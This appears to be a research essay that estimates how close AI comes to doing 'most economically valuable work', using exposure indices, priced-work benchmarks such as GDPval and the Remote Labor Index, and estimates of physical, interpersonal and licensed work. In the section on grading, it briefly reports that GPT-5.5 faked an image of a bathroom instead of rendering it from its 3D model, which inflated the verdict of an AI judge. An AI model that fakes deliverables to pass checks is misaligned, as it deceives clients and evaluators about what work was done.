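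Exposure rises more steeply with pay in the newer indices. In the 2023 index, the highest-paid fifth is 2.8 times as exposed as the lowest-paid, compared with 3.9 times in the plain average and 4.9 times in the calibrated index. Some of this increase may be an artefact. Claude's users do mostly knowledge work, so calibrating to their usage favours models that give low scores to other work. The news passages also come mainly from business and technology outlets, which cover office software far better than physical and in-person work.

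*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method and reaches a much lower figure. It estimates that AI is technically capable of work worth 11.7% of US wage value, or about $1.2 trillion. The same calculation, limited to the computing and technology jobs where AI adoption is most visible, gives 2.2%, or about $211 billion. This smaller figure also measures technical capability, not adoption. As a check, the researchers sorted states into three tiers by the smaller figure and by actual Claude use. The tiers matched for 69% of states, compared with a little over a third expected by chance.

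Chopra and colleagues infer what AI can do from the tools on the market. They catalogued more than 13,000 tools, including add-ons that connect language models to other software and products that automate office workflows. A language model read each tool's description and predicted which skills in government job data the tool could perform, and people reviewed the results. A skill counts as automatable if a language model can use existing tools for the relevant tasks. Their index weights each skill by its importance in an occupation and uses wages to convert the result into dollars.

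This is weak evidence of human-level performance because the procedure never compares a tool's work with a person's. A product description might include the fact that a tool extracts figures from invoices, but not that it gets one invoice in twenty wrong. The method also assumes that a skill AI shows in one occupation carries over to others, which tends to raise the estimate, but it leaves out robots and anything a frontier model can do that nobody has packaged as a tool, which lowers it. Chopra and colleagues call their figures an upper bound in one place and conservative in another, and there is some basis for both. Their other check found that jobs with similar skill profiles tend to be ones people move between, which supports their description of human work but is not evidence about AI.

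The Iceberg Index measures whether a suitable tool exists for a skill, while the other indices measure whether AI would halve the time a task takes. The gap between 11.7% and 31–40% therefore may not reflect any disagreement about what AI can do. The higher range better estimates how much paid work AI could greatly speed up, but the judgements behind it changed considerably with the prompt.

### Can exposure measure generality?

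An exposure index compares workers who have AI with workers who don't, while OpenAI's Charter sets a much harder test by comparing the AI system itself with the worker. Suppose a translator needs four hours for a report, or two if she corrects an AI draft full of mistakes. The task is fully exposed, even though the AI's translation is worse than hers. If every task in the economy were like this, exposure would be 100%, but people would still work half the hours and AI might not outperform them at any task.

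A technology can save time on a task without being able to perform it alone, as older technologies show. Compared with a typewriter, a word processor cuts the time it takes to revise a contract by far more than half, with no loss of quality. The exposure test would therefore have found tasks exposed to word processors in almost every office, but nobody would call a word processor generally intelligent. In 2023, GPT-4 rated every task that mathematicians do as directly exposed, when no chatbot could have replaced a mathematician. Saving time on a task is nevertheless easy to confuse with being able to perform it. Anthropic's chart describes its 94% figure as the share of tasks that language models "could theoretically perform", although the underlying ratings are only about saving time.

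Exposure does give some indication of how widely useful AI is across jobs. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, which would not be true of a chess program. But a tool can be useful in many jobs without reaching a professional standard in any of them.

Exposure could also set an upper limit on the share of work at which AI outperforms people. If an AI system can do a task better than an unaided person, handing the task over should save the worker more than half the time, so the task should count as exposed. In both of Mouchel and colleagues' main indices, average exposure weighted by headcount stays below 40%, even when tasks that need software not yet built are counted in full. Weighting by pay instead would probably add a few points but still leave the average below half, so no current system would meet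 the Charter's threshold of "most" work.

However, that conclusion depends on how accurate the labels are. When the same seven models worked without the extra passages and instructions, their average task score rose from 31% to 47%, with software that hasn't been built yet counted at half credit. Full credit would raise the score further, possibly above 50%. Because the ceiling changes this much with the prompt, it can't be used to rule out that a system meets the Charter's definition.

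## What do benchmarks that price completed work show?

Exposure indices depend on judgements about which tasks AI could speed up. A more direct approach is to give an AI system paid work and compare the result with a professional's. If each job has a price, researchers can count both the tasks the system passed and the money it would have earned. These two measures can differ widely. A system that completes nine $50 jobs but fails one $5,000 job passes 90% of the tasks and earns about 8% of the available money.

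### Jobs that clients paid for

*SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on freelance software jobs whose real payouts total $1 million. The payouts range from $50 for a small bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. Automated tests grade the coding jobs. In other tasks, the system chooses between competing proposals for a job and passes if it picks the same one as the original manager. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models tested in February 2025, would have earned a little over $400,000, though it failed most of the tasks. All of the jobs are in software, so a system could earn the full $1 million and still be unable to do other kinds of work, such as architecture.

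*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a much wider range of work, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The researchers, from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork. The freelancers sold samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After filtering and some additions from elsewhere, the benchmark has 240 projects. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the job, the work a professional delivered, and the time and price the professional reported. The prices total $143,991. Half the projects cost $200 or less, but the most expensive cost over $10,000.

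Three people compare the AI system's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate, and "dollars earned" is the combined price of those projects. Mazeika and colleagues published both figures for the first systems they tested, which makes a direct comparison possible. (The project counts here follow from the published percentages.)

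| AI system | Projects passed | Share of projects | Dollars earned | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5, command line | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, desktop control | 2 | 0.8% | $858 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

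Every system earned a smaller share of the total money than its share of projects completed, because the projects it completed paid less than average. The six that Manus completed were worth $287 on average, compared with $600 for the whole set. Ranking the systems by earnings instead of projects completed also changes their order. Grok 4 earned the same amount from five projects as GPT-5 did from two when GPT-5 controlled a desktop computer.

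These differences come from only a few projects, and dollar totals are even noisier than project counts. A single $10,000 project makes up 7% of the total value, and completing it would have multiplied Manus's earnings almost sevenfold.

The projects can also be weighted in different ways, even when their market prices are known. Mazeika and colleagues calculate what they call autoflation, the percentage fall in the total cost of the 240 projects if clients used AI wherever it did acceptable work more cheaply. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $1,000, and an AI system can complete only the $200 one, for $20. The total cost falls from $1,300 to $1,120, so autoflation is 14%. The benchmark's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, defines a similar measure, "cost savings", as the percentage saved on each project, averaged across all projects. In the example, the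 savings are 90% on one project and zero on the other two, which average 30%. This figure is more than twice as high because cost savings weights projects equally, while autoflation weights them by price.

### How GDPval uses money

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, uses economic value mainly to decide which tasks to include. Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those in which digital tasks made up at least 60% of the work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each of the 44 selected occupations, or 1,320 in total, based on work they had done.

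Each task has a dollar value, based on hours and median wages as in Joules-to-GDP. The values run from $9 to $32,029, but they don't affect the headline score. For that score, experts in the relevant occupation compare unlabeled work by the AI system and a professional. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the AI system's work or rate the two equally, and every task counts the same. Patwardhan and colleagues also report results by sector, occupation, file type and task length, but don't weight any of these by dollar value.

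Dollar weights could change the score a great deal. Among the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public and used for its main results, the average value is $398 and the median is $175. The published quartiles imply that the lower-valued half of the tasks accounts for at most 17% of the total value. A system that won on every task in that half and lost on all the others would score 50% if all tasks counted equally, but at most 17% if they were weighted by dollar value. The systems that Patwardhan and colleagues tested did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. Longer tasks are usually worth more, so a dollar-weighted score would probably have been lower than the published one.

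Counting tasks equally also gives every occupation the same weight. The five occupations in professional, scientific and technical services together supply 25 of the 220 tasks, or 11% of the score, and so do the five in real estate. But workers in the professional services group earn about a quarter of the 44 occupations' combined pay, while those in the real estate group earn about 2%.

APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, is less closely tied to money. It covers the well-paid jobs of investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, describes its 480 tasks, which professionals wrote for the benchmark. In one, the system has to work out what shareholders would receive if a company became a real estate investment trust. In another, it must decide whether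 a data breach exposed personal data as European law defines it. An AI model grades the answers against a checklist of facts. The task writers also used AI models to make the tasks harder, so a low score may not mean that a system would fail at a typical day's work in a bank.

The benchmarks' dollar values are not directly comparable, because a dollar earned on one can represent far more work than a dollar earned on another. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index cost a little over $20 per hour, while GDPval's public tasks cost about $42. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time, the average length of an APEX-Agents task, could cost more than an average freelance project that took 29 hours.

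### How quickly have scores risen?

| Benchmark | Average time for a person | Best score at launch | Newest score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, by February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 2.5% (Manus) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, by July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, by February 2026) |

GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to "outperform" people, so only the wins should count towards its definition, though they still cover most of the tasks. The figure is out of date, because OpenAI has since released several stronger models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, has run some of them on GDPval tasks, including GPT-6 Astra. But according to Brand and Burnham, its version compares AI systems only with one another. It can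 rank the newer models but can't show how often they beat a professional.

The newest results for the Remote Labor Index come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8% of the projects (38 of 240), compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* put Fable 5's figure at 16.1%.) The previous best was 4.2%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 passed only five more projects than GPT-5.5, but Fable 5's lead is hard to attribute to chance.

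Some of the rise from 2.5% reflects the extra time, tools and feedback given to the AI systems. In the original tests, a system had one hour per project and little suitable software. The newer systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor when a task needed one. A second AI agent also criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it. These changes can't easily explain the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, since both had them, though Fable 5 also had three times the budget.

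The new results report automation rates but not dollars earned, so it isn't clear how much of the $143,991 Fable 5 would have received. The gap between the two measures may have narrowed since 2025. The newer systems did about as well on projects that took freelancers a long time as on quick ones, or slightly better. Longer projects also tended to pay more, so these systems were probably no longer completing only the low-paying ones.

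### Why are the scores so far apart?

In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. All three are presented as measures of economically valuable work, so an estimate of how close AI had come to the Charter's definition would have depended heavily on which one was used. In their review, Brand and Burnham attribute much of the difference to the content of the tasks and how the AI systems had to carry them out.

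GDPval's instructions give the system nearly everything it needs. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to write a report on an insurance claim, and the two field reports it should draw on are attached. An employee would often have to work out that those reports mattered and then find them. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much such guidance helps by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to look in a file and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

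APEX-Agents requires systems to do more of this searching. Its folders contain duplicates, half-finished work and documents about other clients, which may explain part of the gap between its scores and GDPval's. The extra searching can't explain why the Remote Labor Index is harder still, because its projects, like GDPval's tasks, come with only the files they need.

The low scores seem to reflect the kind of work tested. Mazeika and colleagues needed evaluators to inspect every result in a web browser, so they left out work such as back-end programming and included a large share of visual and audio projects. One project was a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations of its features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another was an arrangement of *Singing in the Rain* for a particular set of instruments. AI systems are generally worse at such work than at writing and coding. The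 low scores are therefore good evidence that AI could not replace a typical freelance animator, but much weaker evidence about office work. GDPval has the opposite bias, since most of its tasks involve research and writing.

Scores also depend on the test software. The systems worked on Linux computers, which can't run popular programs such as Photoshop or the design tool Fusion 360, so they had to use free alternatives. Command-line systems made videos with a separate AI model, Veo 3, and Veo's trouble with written text counted against them. APEX-Agents supplies 79 custom tools, many of which repackage standard tools the models can already use. Brand and Burnham suspect that both benchmarks understated what the models could do. The Center for AI Safety has since improved its setup, but its scores still reflect both the model and its tools.

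Brand and Burnham also thought that the length of the projects partly explained the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. The later results count against this, at least within the benchmark, because the success rate did not fall as projects got longer. An AI system can fail to transcribe music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly, yet it might finish in minutes digital art that would take a person hours. On GDPval, where the tasks are more alike, length did affect the results.

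None of the three benchmarks allows interaction. The system receives one request and submits one set of files, whereas a freelancer would ask the client what they meant and show them a draft. The scores therefore probably overstate how well systems can do whole jobs, since dealing with clients is a large part of many jobs. But they may understate how well systems can do particular tasks, because a person who couldn't ask questions would sometimes misunderstand the brief too.

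The reliability of the grading also differs. Pairs of experts judging the same GDPval work agreed 71% of the time. The figure for the Remote Labor Index was 94%, but graders can agree easily when nearly all the work they judge fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to decline as AI systems produce more complex work.

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier systems. The judge ranked systems in roughly the right order but passed the newest ones' projects two to three times as often as human evaluators did. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. Spotting this requires opening the 3D model,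 and AI systems are still unreliable at operating such software. Brand and Burnham consider AI grading reasonable for APEX-Agents, where the judge only checks for specific facts. AI grading is a bigger concern for calculations such as Joules-to-GDP, which used an AI judge on whole pieces of GDPval work.

### Is completed work worth its full price?

A dollars-earned figure credits an AI system with the full price of every job it passes. An employer wouldn't save that much, because someone has to check the work and redo whatever is wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the effect for an expert who asks an AI system for one attempt, reviews it and does the task alone if the attempt isn't good enough:

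*expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − success rate) × expert's time*

On average, GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, a review took 109 minutes, and an expert working alone took 404 minutes. GPT-5's success rate was 39%, so the expected time is:

*4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes*

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it would have saved only 11% of the expert's time and reduced costs from $361 to about $307 per task. A system has to succeed on about 28% of tasks before it saves any time, so GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down. With the same review time, a system that succeeded on 74% of tasks would cut the total to about 219 minutes, just short of the halving that Eloundou and colleagues require before they count a task as exposed to AI. The estimated savings may be too low, because people get faster at reviewing AI work with practice and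 experts' own work often needs checking too.

It also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost and rated about 3% of them as catastrophic failures, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. That is roughly one in 55 of all tasks. At the average value of $398 per task, GPT-5's successes on 55 tasks would be worth about $8,500, so a single undetected mistake that cost the employer $10,000 would exceed their total value. Most of the failures were much milder, and the most common rating was that the work was usable but not as good as the professional's, but a win-or-tie rate counts both kinds of failure as zero.

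Running costs are also becoming significant. The Remote Labor Index's budget was $30 per project at launch but $150 for Claude Fable 5. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 on a project at the median price of $200, the client would save $50, before paying anyone to check the result. The automation rate would count the project as a full success.

### From automated projects to lost wages

The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) places the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% next to a different kind of dollar figure, the wages that workers lose when companies replace them with AI. The dashboard, a public website, combines data on job cuts that companies attribute to AI with the affected workers' average salaries to estimate the loss per person in each US state. It doesn't subtract from these losses the wages from jobs that AI creates, gains in productivity, or the pay of workers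 who find new jobs. Its totals are therefore closer to the wages attached to announced cuts than to the net effect of AI on pay.

The announcement cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies directly attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. If each of those jobs paid $90,000, the announcement's figure for a software engineer, the lost wages would total $9 billion a year, or about 0.1% of all US pay. The true effect could be larger, since companies can stop hiring without announcing it, or smaller, since blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales. Like payrolls, these counts record employers' decisions and not what AI systems can do, so they don't conflict with an automation rate of 15.8%.

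### What would a perfect GDPval score cover?

An AI system that beat the professionals on every GDPval task would cover less than a third of paid work in the United States, measured by wages, even on the generous assumption that a perfect score means it outperforms people at everything the benchmark's 44 occupations do. Those occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. That is 32% of a US wage bill of $9.4 trillion, which is a low estimate. The figures in Chopra and colleagues' Iceberg Index imply a wage bill closer to $10 trillion, which would lower the share to about 30%.

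A stricter calculation gives a much lower figure. An occupation qualifies for GDPval if digital tasks make up at least 60% of it, but its whole wage bill counts towards the $3 trillion. If every occupation were at that minimum and pay were spread evenly across tasks, the digital part would be worth $1.8 trillion, or 19% of the lower wage bill. GDPval also leaves out digital work that depends on talking to other people, a company's own software, personal data or unwritten knowledge. The 220 public tasks draw on only 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O\*NET lists for these occupations, about 14%. If success on those 208 tasks were no evidence about the rest, a perfect score would cover about 4% of the wage bill.

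The right figure is probably between 4% and 32%. A system that can write an excellent legal memo can usually write a good contract too, so counting only the tasks tested would be unreasonable. But excellent memos are weaker evidence that it could win over a client or negotiate with the other side's lawyers. Brand and Burnham reach a similar view about the three benchmarks they reviewed. They expect high scores to mean that professionals spend more time delegating and checking work, as programmers already do, but they don't think such scores would show that AI could take over whole jobs.

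Even the highest figure, 32%, is well short of the Charter's "most". To reach half the wage bill, a system with a perfect GDPval score would still have to outperform people at another $1.7 trillion of work in occupations that GDPval doesn't test.

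## How much wage value lies in physical, interpersonal and accountable work?

Much of the wage bill goes to work that is physical, involves talking with people, or requires someone to be accountable for the result. GDPval tests none of these. An AI system that handles only files, however well, may therefore be unable to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", as OpenAI's Charter requires. There are reasonable estimates for physical work, but the figures for interpersonal and accountable work are much rougher because wage statistics have no category for either. Many jobs also involve more than one of these kinds of work.

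### How much work needs a body?

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used O\*NET surveys to rule out occupations that people clearly can't do from home, such as those whose workers are outdoors every day or rate operating vehicles and equipment as very important. The remaining occupations make up 37% of US jobs and 46% of wages. An AI system that outperformed people at all of these jobs, but at nothing else, would therefore cover less than half of US work, whether measured by jobs or by wages.

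Dingel and Neiman calculated the 46% share of wages by assuming that every occupation works the same hours. They also call their estimate an upper bound, because they ignored many things that make working from home difficult but not impossible. They counted 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which was more plausible in April 2020, when many schools were teaching remotely. Counting teachers as unable to work from home lowers the 37% share of jobs by about six points. When Dingel and Neiman instead judged each occupation by hand, they got 32% of jobs and 42% of wages.

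Newer data mostly describe how much people work remotely rather than how much they could. Hansen, Lambert and colleagues, in *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, classified nearly 600 million job adverts and found that the share of US adverts offering at least one remote day a week more than tripled between 2019 and 2026. In California, one employee in eight now works mainly from home, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The Rise of Remote Work* (2026). Employers' preferences affect both figures, and neither is a share of pay.

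A newer estimate classifies tasks instead of whole jobs. Physical tasks take up 46% of US working hours and cognitive or interpersonal tasks the other 54%, according to El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026), an account of a study by Anthropic. The 54% can exceed Dingel and Neiman's 37% of jobs because a nurse who spends two hours a day on notes adds nothing to their total but adds two hours to this one. The same remote-only system could therefore do less than half of all paid work if measured by whole jobs, but more than half if measured by tasks.

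Physical work probably makes up a smaller share of wages than of hours, because it tends to pay less. El Español gives average pay of $22.88 an hour in jobs highly exposed to robots and $52.97 in unexposed jobs. If every physical hour earned the lower rate and every other hour the higher one, physical tasks would account for only 27% of wages. That is too low, since surgeons and pilots earn a lot for physical work. The true share probably lies between 27% and 46%, the physical share of hours.

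### Moravec's paradox

AI has made faster progress on mathematics than on folding laundry, although people find mathematics much harder. This is an instance of Moravec's paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec described in the 1980s: tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. The usual explanation is that natural selection refined movement and perception over hundreds of millions of years, so nearly everyone is extremely good at them and doesn't notice how difficult they are. Mathematics is too recent for evolution to have made most people good at it.

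Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned this explanation into scores for about 19,000 O\*NET tasks. Three AI models rated each task from 0 to 2 on four factors:

- how much people differ in their performance, as a sign that evolution has not perfected the skill
- how much data exists for training AI on the task
- how far the task depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily put into words
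- how large an advantage the human brain has over artificial neural networks

The four count equally, and tasks that O\*NET labels as core to an occupation count double. Management, science and engineering jobs scored as the most automatable, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs as the least. Higher-paid jobs tended to score higher.

The index can't confirm the theory, because the models were instructed to score tasks by it. Some examples in the instructions came from software, which may have favoured similar work. Pharmacy technicians reached the top five largely because one model rated almost every job with "technician" in its title as highly automatable. Schaal also describes the link between tacit knowledge and pay as positive in some passages and negative in others, so conclusions shouldn't rely heavily on that factor.

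Better evidence for the pattern comes from a study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, in which workers rated language models' output on tasks from their own fields. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) uses those ratings to estimate the share of tasks that the models complete acceptably without human edits. The share ranges from 12% in construction and mining to 52% in computer and mathematical work. The ratings pool 41 models released between 2023 and 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but the ranking of fields may well still hold.

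### What can robots do in 2026?

Robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, or 34% of all working hours, according to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026). They can do most of this work only under restricted conditions. The hours in this table follow from the percentages that El Español reports.

| Where today's robots can do the task | Share of physical work | Share of all working hours |
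|---|---|---|
| Only in places built around the robot, such as assembly lines | 50% | 23% |
| In less controlled places, including public roads | 24% | 11% |
| Nowhere | 26% | 12% |

The 11% is a fairer measure of where robots could take over work as it is now, because people don't need a building designed around them. Taxi drivers have the highest exposure of any sizeable occupation. Nurses and general repairers have little, because their work requires dexterity that robots lack even in controlled settings. Small differences between workplaces matter too. Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter* points out that robots handle goods more easily in a warehouse adapted for them than on a shop's shelves. The ratings come partly from Anthropic's own model, Claude, so they share the weakness of other exposure indices.

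Anthropic estimates that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. In hand packing, for example, a robot costs $45,400 a year and a worker costs $49,000. But robots cost roughly four to six times as much as people for welding, cleaning or washing dishes. If robot prices keep falling at about 3% a year, the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%, by which time prices would have fallen by about 70%. A breakthrough in general-purpose robots could make this happen much sooner, but Sartor and colleagues note that humanoid robots have yet to show that they can do useful work with their hands.

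Robots could get credit for physical work that makes up as much as a third of all working hours if the Charter's "outperform" ignores cost, but for almost none if it includes cost. Even a third is generous, because a robot that can perform a task may still be slower or clumsier than a person.

Wage weights also give an AI system less credit than headcount weights do for manual work that would need a robot, and more for the office work that software handles best. Sartor and colleagues rated how closely robot capabilities relate to the abilities each occupation uses, and found that exposure to robots is higher in low-paid work. The ranking of 22 occupation groups by exposure to robots is almost the exact reverse of their ranking by exposure to AI software. The robot index only ranks occupations, and Sartor and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on where robots could matter, regardless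 of robots' present abilities or cost.

### Work with people

Pay for social skills has grown along with the number of jobs that need them. Deming calculates in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labour force between 1980 and 2012, while jobs heavy on mathematics but light on social contact shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and wages grew especially strongly in jobs that require both. A 2015 NBER digest of an earlier version, published under the same title, adds that nearly all job growth since 1980 had been in occupations that rely relatively heavily on social skills.

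Deming's explanation is that social skills reduce the time teams spend coordinating. If one engineer is better at design and another at testing, both gain by trading tasks, as long as explaining and coordinating the work takes less time than the trade saves. On this account, much of the return to social skill appears in the pay of engineers and managers, not just of salespeople and carers. That part can't be separated from the pay for technical skill in the wage data, which end in 2012, long before language models could hold a conversation.

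The Anthropic robot study gives a lower estimate of interpersonal work. About 20% of working time is exposed to neither robots nor language models. Physical tasks beyond today's robots account for about 12 percentage points of that, and Anthropic describes the remaining work, roughly 8% of working time, as highly interpersonal. The 8% is best read as a minimum, because much other interpersonal work counts as exposed if AI speeds up part of it.

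Neither estimate shows how well AI deals with people, and some studies assume the answer. The consultancy BCG, for instance, counts a task as automatable only if it needs no substantial emotional intelligence, negotiation or complex interpersonal judgement. That rule would count negotiation as not automatable even if an AI system negotiated better than any human. "Interpersonal" also covers a wide range of abilities. Selling insurance by phone requires only words and a voice, but comforting a frightened patient may require a hand on the shoulder, or may depend on the patient knowing that someone cares.

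### Work that someone must answer for

Some work is only useful if an identifiable person or organisation takes responsibility for it. A licence is the state's permission for a named person to practise, usually given after training and an examination, and the state can take it away. Liability is the duty to compensate people for harm. A signature records who has accepted responsibility, so when a structural engineer signs a set of drawings, the builder can rely on them and the owner knows whom to sue if the building cracks.

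Signing off on work takes seconds, so weights based on working time give it almost no value. Its market value may be much higher. Suppose a firm pays a licensed engineer $100,000 and would pay $70,000 for the same work from someone who couldn't sign. The licence would then account for 30% of the salary, though the engineer spends perhaps 1% of the year signing. Some of that $30,000 may not be pay for taking responsibility, because licensing also raises salaries by limiting how many people can compete for the work.

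Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this part of work to gain in value as AI improves. Their argument compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having people check the result. Cheaper computing and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the first cost, but the second depends on human time, which doesn't get cheaper in the same way. The range of tasks AI can do cheaply therefore grows faster than the range people can afford to check. The two costs give four zones:

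| | Cheap to automate | Hard to automate |
|---|---|---|
| **Affordable to check** | Safe Industrial Zone | Human Artisan Zone |
| **Too costly to check** | Runaway Risk Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

They think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code became popular first, since users can judge the output in seconds. As AI takes on longer and riskier tasks, they expect earnings to move towards people and firms that can check its work or insure others against its mistakes. They also expect good checkers to become scarcer, because experts learn their trade through the junior work that AI is taking over. They doubt that AI can make up for this shortage by checking AI, since similar systems tend to miss the same mistakes.

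The GDPval timings support part of this argument, since experts took about 24 times as long to review GPT-5's work as GPT-5 took to produce it. But Catalini and colleagues offer a theoretical model, and its weakest point is the claim that checking won't get much cheaper. Software tests already check some code faster than a programmer could read it, and other fields may develop similar aids. Even if checking stays expensive, the people who do it may not be well paid. Catalini and colleagues warn that firms will be tempted to skip the checks and leave others to bear the damage.

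If the argument is right, wage weights will shift away from the tasks AI does well. Suppose an analyst spends nine hours writing a report and one hour checking it, and AI takes over the writing at almost no cost. The AI does 90% of the job under the old weights but close to none of it under the new ones, because all the remaining pay goes to the person who checks.

### How far do the parts overlap?

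The shares of physical, interpersonal and accountable work can't be added up because they overlap. A nurse's work is all three, a roofer's is mainly physical, and a lawyer's is mostly interpersonal and accountable. One can roughly estimate the overlap by applying Dingel and Neiman's work-from-home share for each occupation group to the employment counts in Sartor and colleagues' study.

Sales, management, healthcare, education, social services, personal care and law rely heavily on dealing with people, and together employ about 36% of the workers counted. Licences are common in healthcare practice, law, education, and architecture and engineering, which together employ about 14%. Everyone in the 14% except the architects and engineers is also in the 36%.

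| Share of workers | Possible from home | Needs presence |
|---|---|---|
| People-centred or commonly licensed occupations | 19% | 20% |
| Other occupations | 18% | 44% |

(The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

These groupings are crude judgements. They count all of a manager's hours as work with people and leave out the licences that electricians and lorry drivers need. The employment counts also miss most computer workers, whose occupational codes have changed. Still, the "possible from home" column totals about the same share of jobs as Dingel and Neiman found. Weighted by pay, the 18% would probably rise to a little over 20%, since jobs that people can do from home tend to pay more.

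A system that could only work remotely and was shut out of every people-centred or licensed occupation would therefore be left with about a fifth of the wage bill. With access to those occupations, it could reach Dingel and Neiman's 46%, so more than half of that share depends on why AI is shut out of them.

### Does the AI lack a capability or only permission?

Suppose an AI system diagnoses patients as accurately as doctors do, at a fraction of the cost, but the law requires a doctor to sign each diagnosis. (Matching a doctor isn't outperforming one, so the example needs the further assumption that lower cost counts.)

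One can argue that the system lacks only permission. A medical graduate knows no more on the day her licence arrives than on the day before, and a foreign surgeon who can't practise in a new country still knows how to operate. If a legislature let AI sign diagnoses, it would be strange to say that the vote had made the system more capable. If permission counted as capability, the same system could be AGI in one country and fall short in another, even though its abilities were identical in both.

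The opposing argument is that answering for the result may be part of the work a patient pays for. A diagnosis that nobody will stand behind is worth less than one from a doctor who could lose her livelihood over it. An AI system has no career or savings to lose, and legislation cannot give it any. Licences are also meant to show that a doctor will recognise an unusual case and ask for help, which a test of typical diagnoses could miss.

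I don't think the second argument fully succeeds, because a hospital or the system's developer could accept liability for it, much as hospitals already do for staff. But the argument does show how hard it is to tell from outside whether a system lacks permission or reliability. An insurer might refuse to cover the system because the law is unclear or because nobody can predict its errors, and only the second reason would point to a missing capability.

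Legal work shows how easily people could confuse legal restrictions on AI with weaknesses in the models. In the ratings that Sartor and colleagues use, workers accepted only 49.8% of the models' output on legal tasks, the lowest rate of any field. Newer models would do better, but at that time quality was clearly a barrier as well as licensing. Usage data like Anthropic's can't separate the two barriers, since both reduce use.

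The answer changes the system's score. Suppose that doctors spend half their working time reaching diagnoses, that the system can't do the other half of their work, and that pay is proportional to time. Suppose also that the system outperforms people at work worth 46% of the economy's wage bill, and that diagnoses and other work it could do but isn't allowed to sign are worth another 6%.

| Treatment of work the system may not sign | Share of the doctor's pay credited | Share of the whole wage bill |
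|---|---|---|
| Full credit, because only permission is missing | 50% | 52% |
| Credit minus checking, if checks take a fifth of the time saved | 40% | 51% |
| No credit, because nobody answers for the result | 0% | 46% |

The system does "most" work in the first two rows and not in the third, with the same abilities throughout.

Some customers who insist on a human would be satisfied if they didn't know that an AI had done the work, and the AI would get credit for that work under Mann's Economic Turing Test. Others value having a person do the work, as mourners might at a funeral. AI could not win that work by improving, so counting it against a system makes the threshold partly a measure of customers' preferences. One could leave such work out of the total. In the example, leaving out the unsigned 6% would give 46 out of 94, or 49%.

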